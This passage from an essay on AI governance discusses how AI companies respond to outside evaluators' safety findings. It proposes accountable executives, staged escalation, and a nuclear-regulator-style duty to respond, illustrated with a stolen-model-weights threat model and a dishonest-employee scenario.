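The study can miss fixes that companies don't announce or credit to an evaluator, so it can't show that AI companies ignore 86 per cent of serious warnings. A company might fix a problem quietly because an announcement would help attackers or attract lawsuits. It might fix the problem in its next model, along with many others, and never mention the evaluator. If a company extended its monitoring after a critical review but didn't credit the reviewer, the study would count no response even though the defences had improved.

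The study's definition also seems to count only mitigations as responses, which excludes a reasoned refusal. But an evaluator can be wrong, and a company that publishes a convincing explanation of why it won't change anything has arguably done its duty.

So companies may have acted on anywhere between 25 of the 179 findings and all of them. If they had fixed half of the other 154 without announcing it, the share with some mitigation would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Even the 25 documented responses don't prove success, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

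Still, a board or a regulator can ask a company privately what it fixed, but people who have to rely on public information can't tell a company that quietly fixes its problems from one that ignores them. The company that ignores them also saves money. Governments have done little to compensate. The Belfer Center study found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

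The study also covers findings about how models behave in tests, and these are often easier to act on than a gap in a threat model. A company can retrain a model that helps with an attack. If an outsider says that the threat model omits dishonest employees, the company may have to change its permissions, its staff screening and its estimate of the remaining risk, and a different person is probably responsible for each.

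### A route into design decisions

An outside threat author therefore needs a way to get each scenario to someone who can change the system. Charnock and colleagues want every developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing outsiders' findings and overseeing the response. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, then report on its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that failed. Casper co-wrote both this proposal and the Belfer study, so the agreement between the two on the need for a formal response isn't independent support for it.

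Anthropic already asks external reviewers to recommend ways of reducing risk, but its rules for these reviews don't require it to answer the recommendations. In practice, it has often revised its reports in response to METR's comments. Most of those revisions changed the reports' arguments, which doesn't make the weights harder to copy.

Regulators can require companies to respond to findings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does in the United States. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. If it finds a violation, it can issue a formal notice, and the owner must normally reply in writing within 20 days, stating what it has done, what else it will do and when it will comply. Many minor violations don't require a written reply, but for serious ones the NRC can impose fines or order a plant to shut down. Meat inspectors have a simpler form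 of power over companies, since American slaughterhouses can't operate without one present.

The nuclear procedure would only partly help an outside threat author, because it applies only when a rule has been broken. If an inspector thinks of an attack that the design basis threat doesn't include, there is no violation and the owner doesn't have to respond. For AI, the duty to respond would have to cover any scenario that the outside author and the company agreed was realistic, or that an appointed arbiter judged realistic if they disagreed.

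The stolen-weights company could assign the entry for the dishonest employee to a named executive, with a deadline before release. Like a company answering a defeater, the executive could change the system, show that the scenario is unrealistic, or accept the risk. The outsider would test any change. If the accepted risk exceeded the limit, the board would have to decide whether to release the model.

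The company could no longer do nothing, but it could still disagree with the findings. This would also address the worry that an outside author might force engineers to defend against unrealistic threats. The Nimrod case shows why accepting a risk needs a second signature. The ministry's team formally accepted the fire hazard, but it relied on an inadequate analysis.

The closer outsiders are to design decisions, the harder it is for them to stay independent. If an outsider suggests the approval server for the weights and the engineers build it, the outsider has a motive to believe it works, just as the engineers do. It would be safer for the outsider to describe the threat and test the result, and leave the choice of defence to the engineers. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may also come to see things its way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who aren't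 embedded should periodically review the findings of those who are, so that someone else could notice if this happens.
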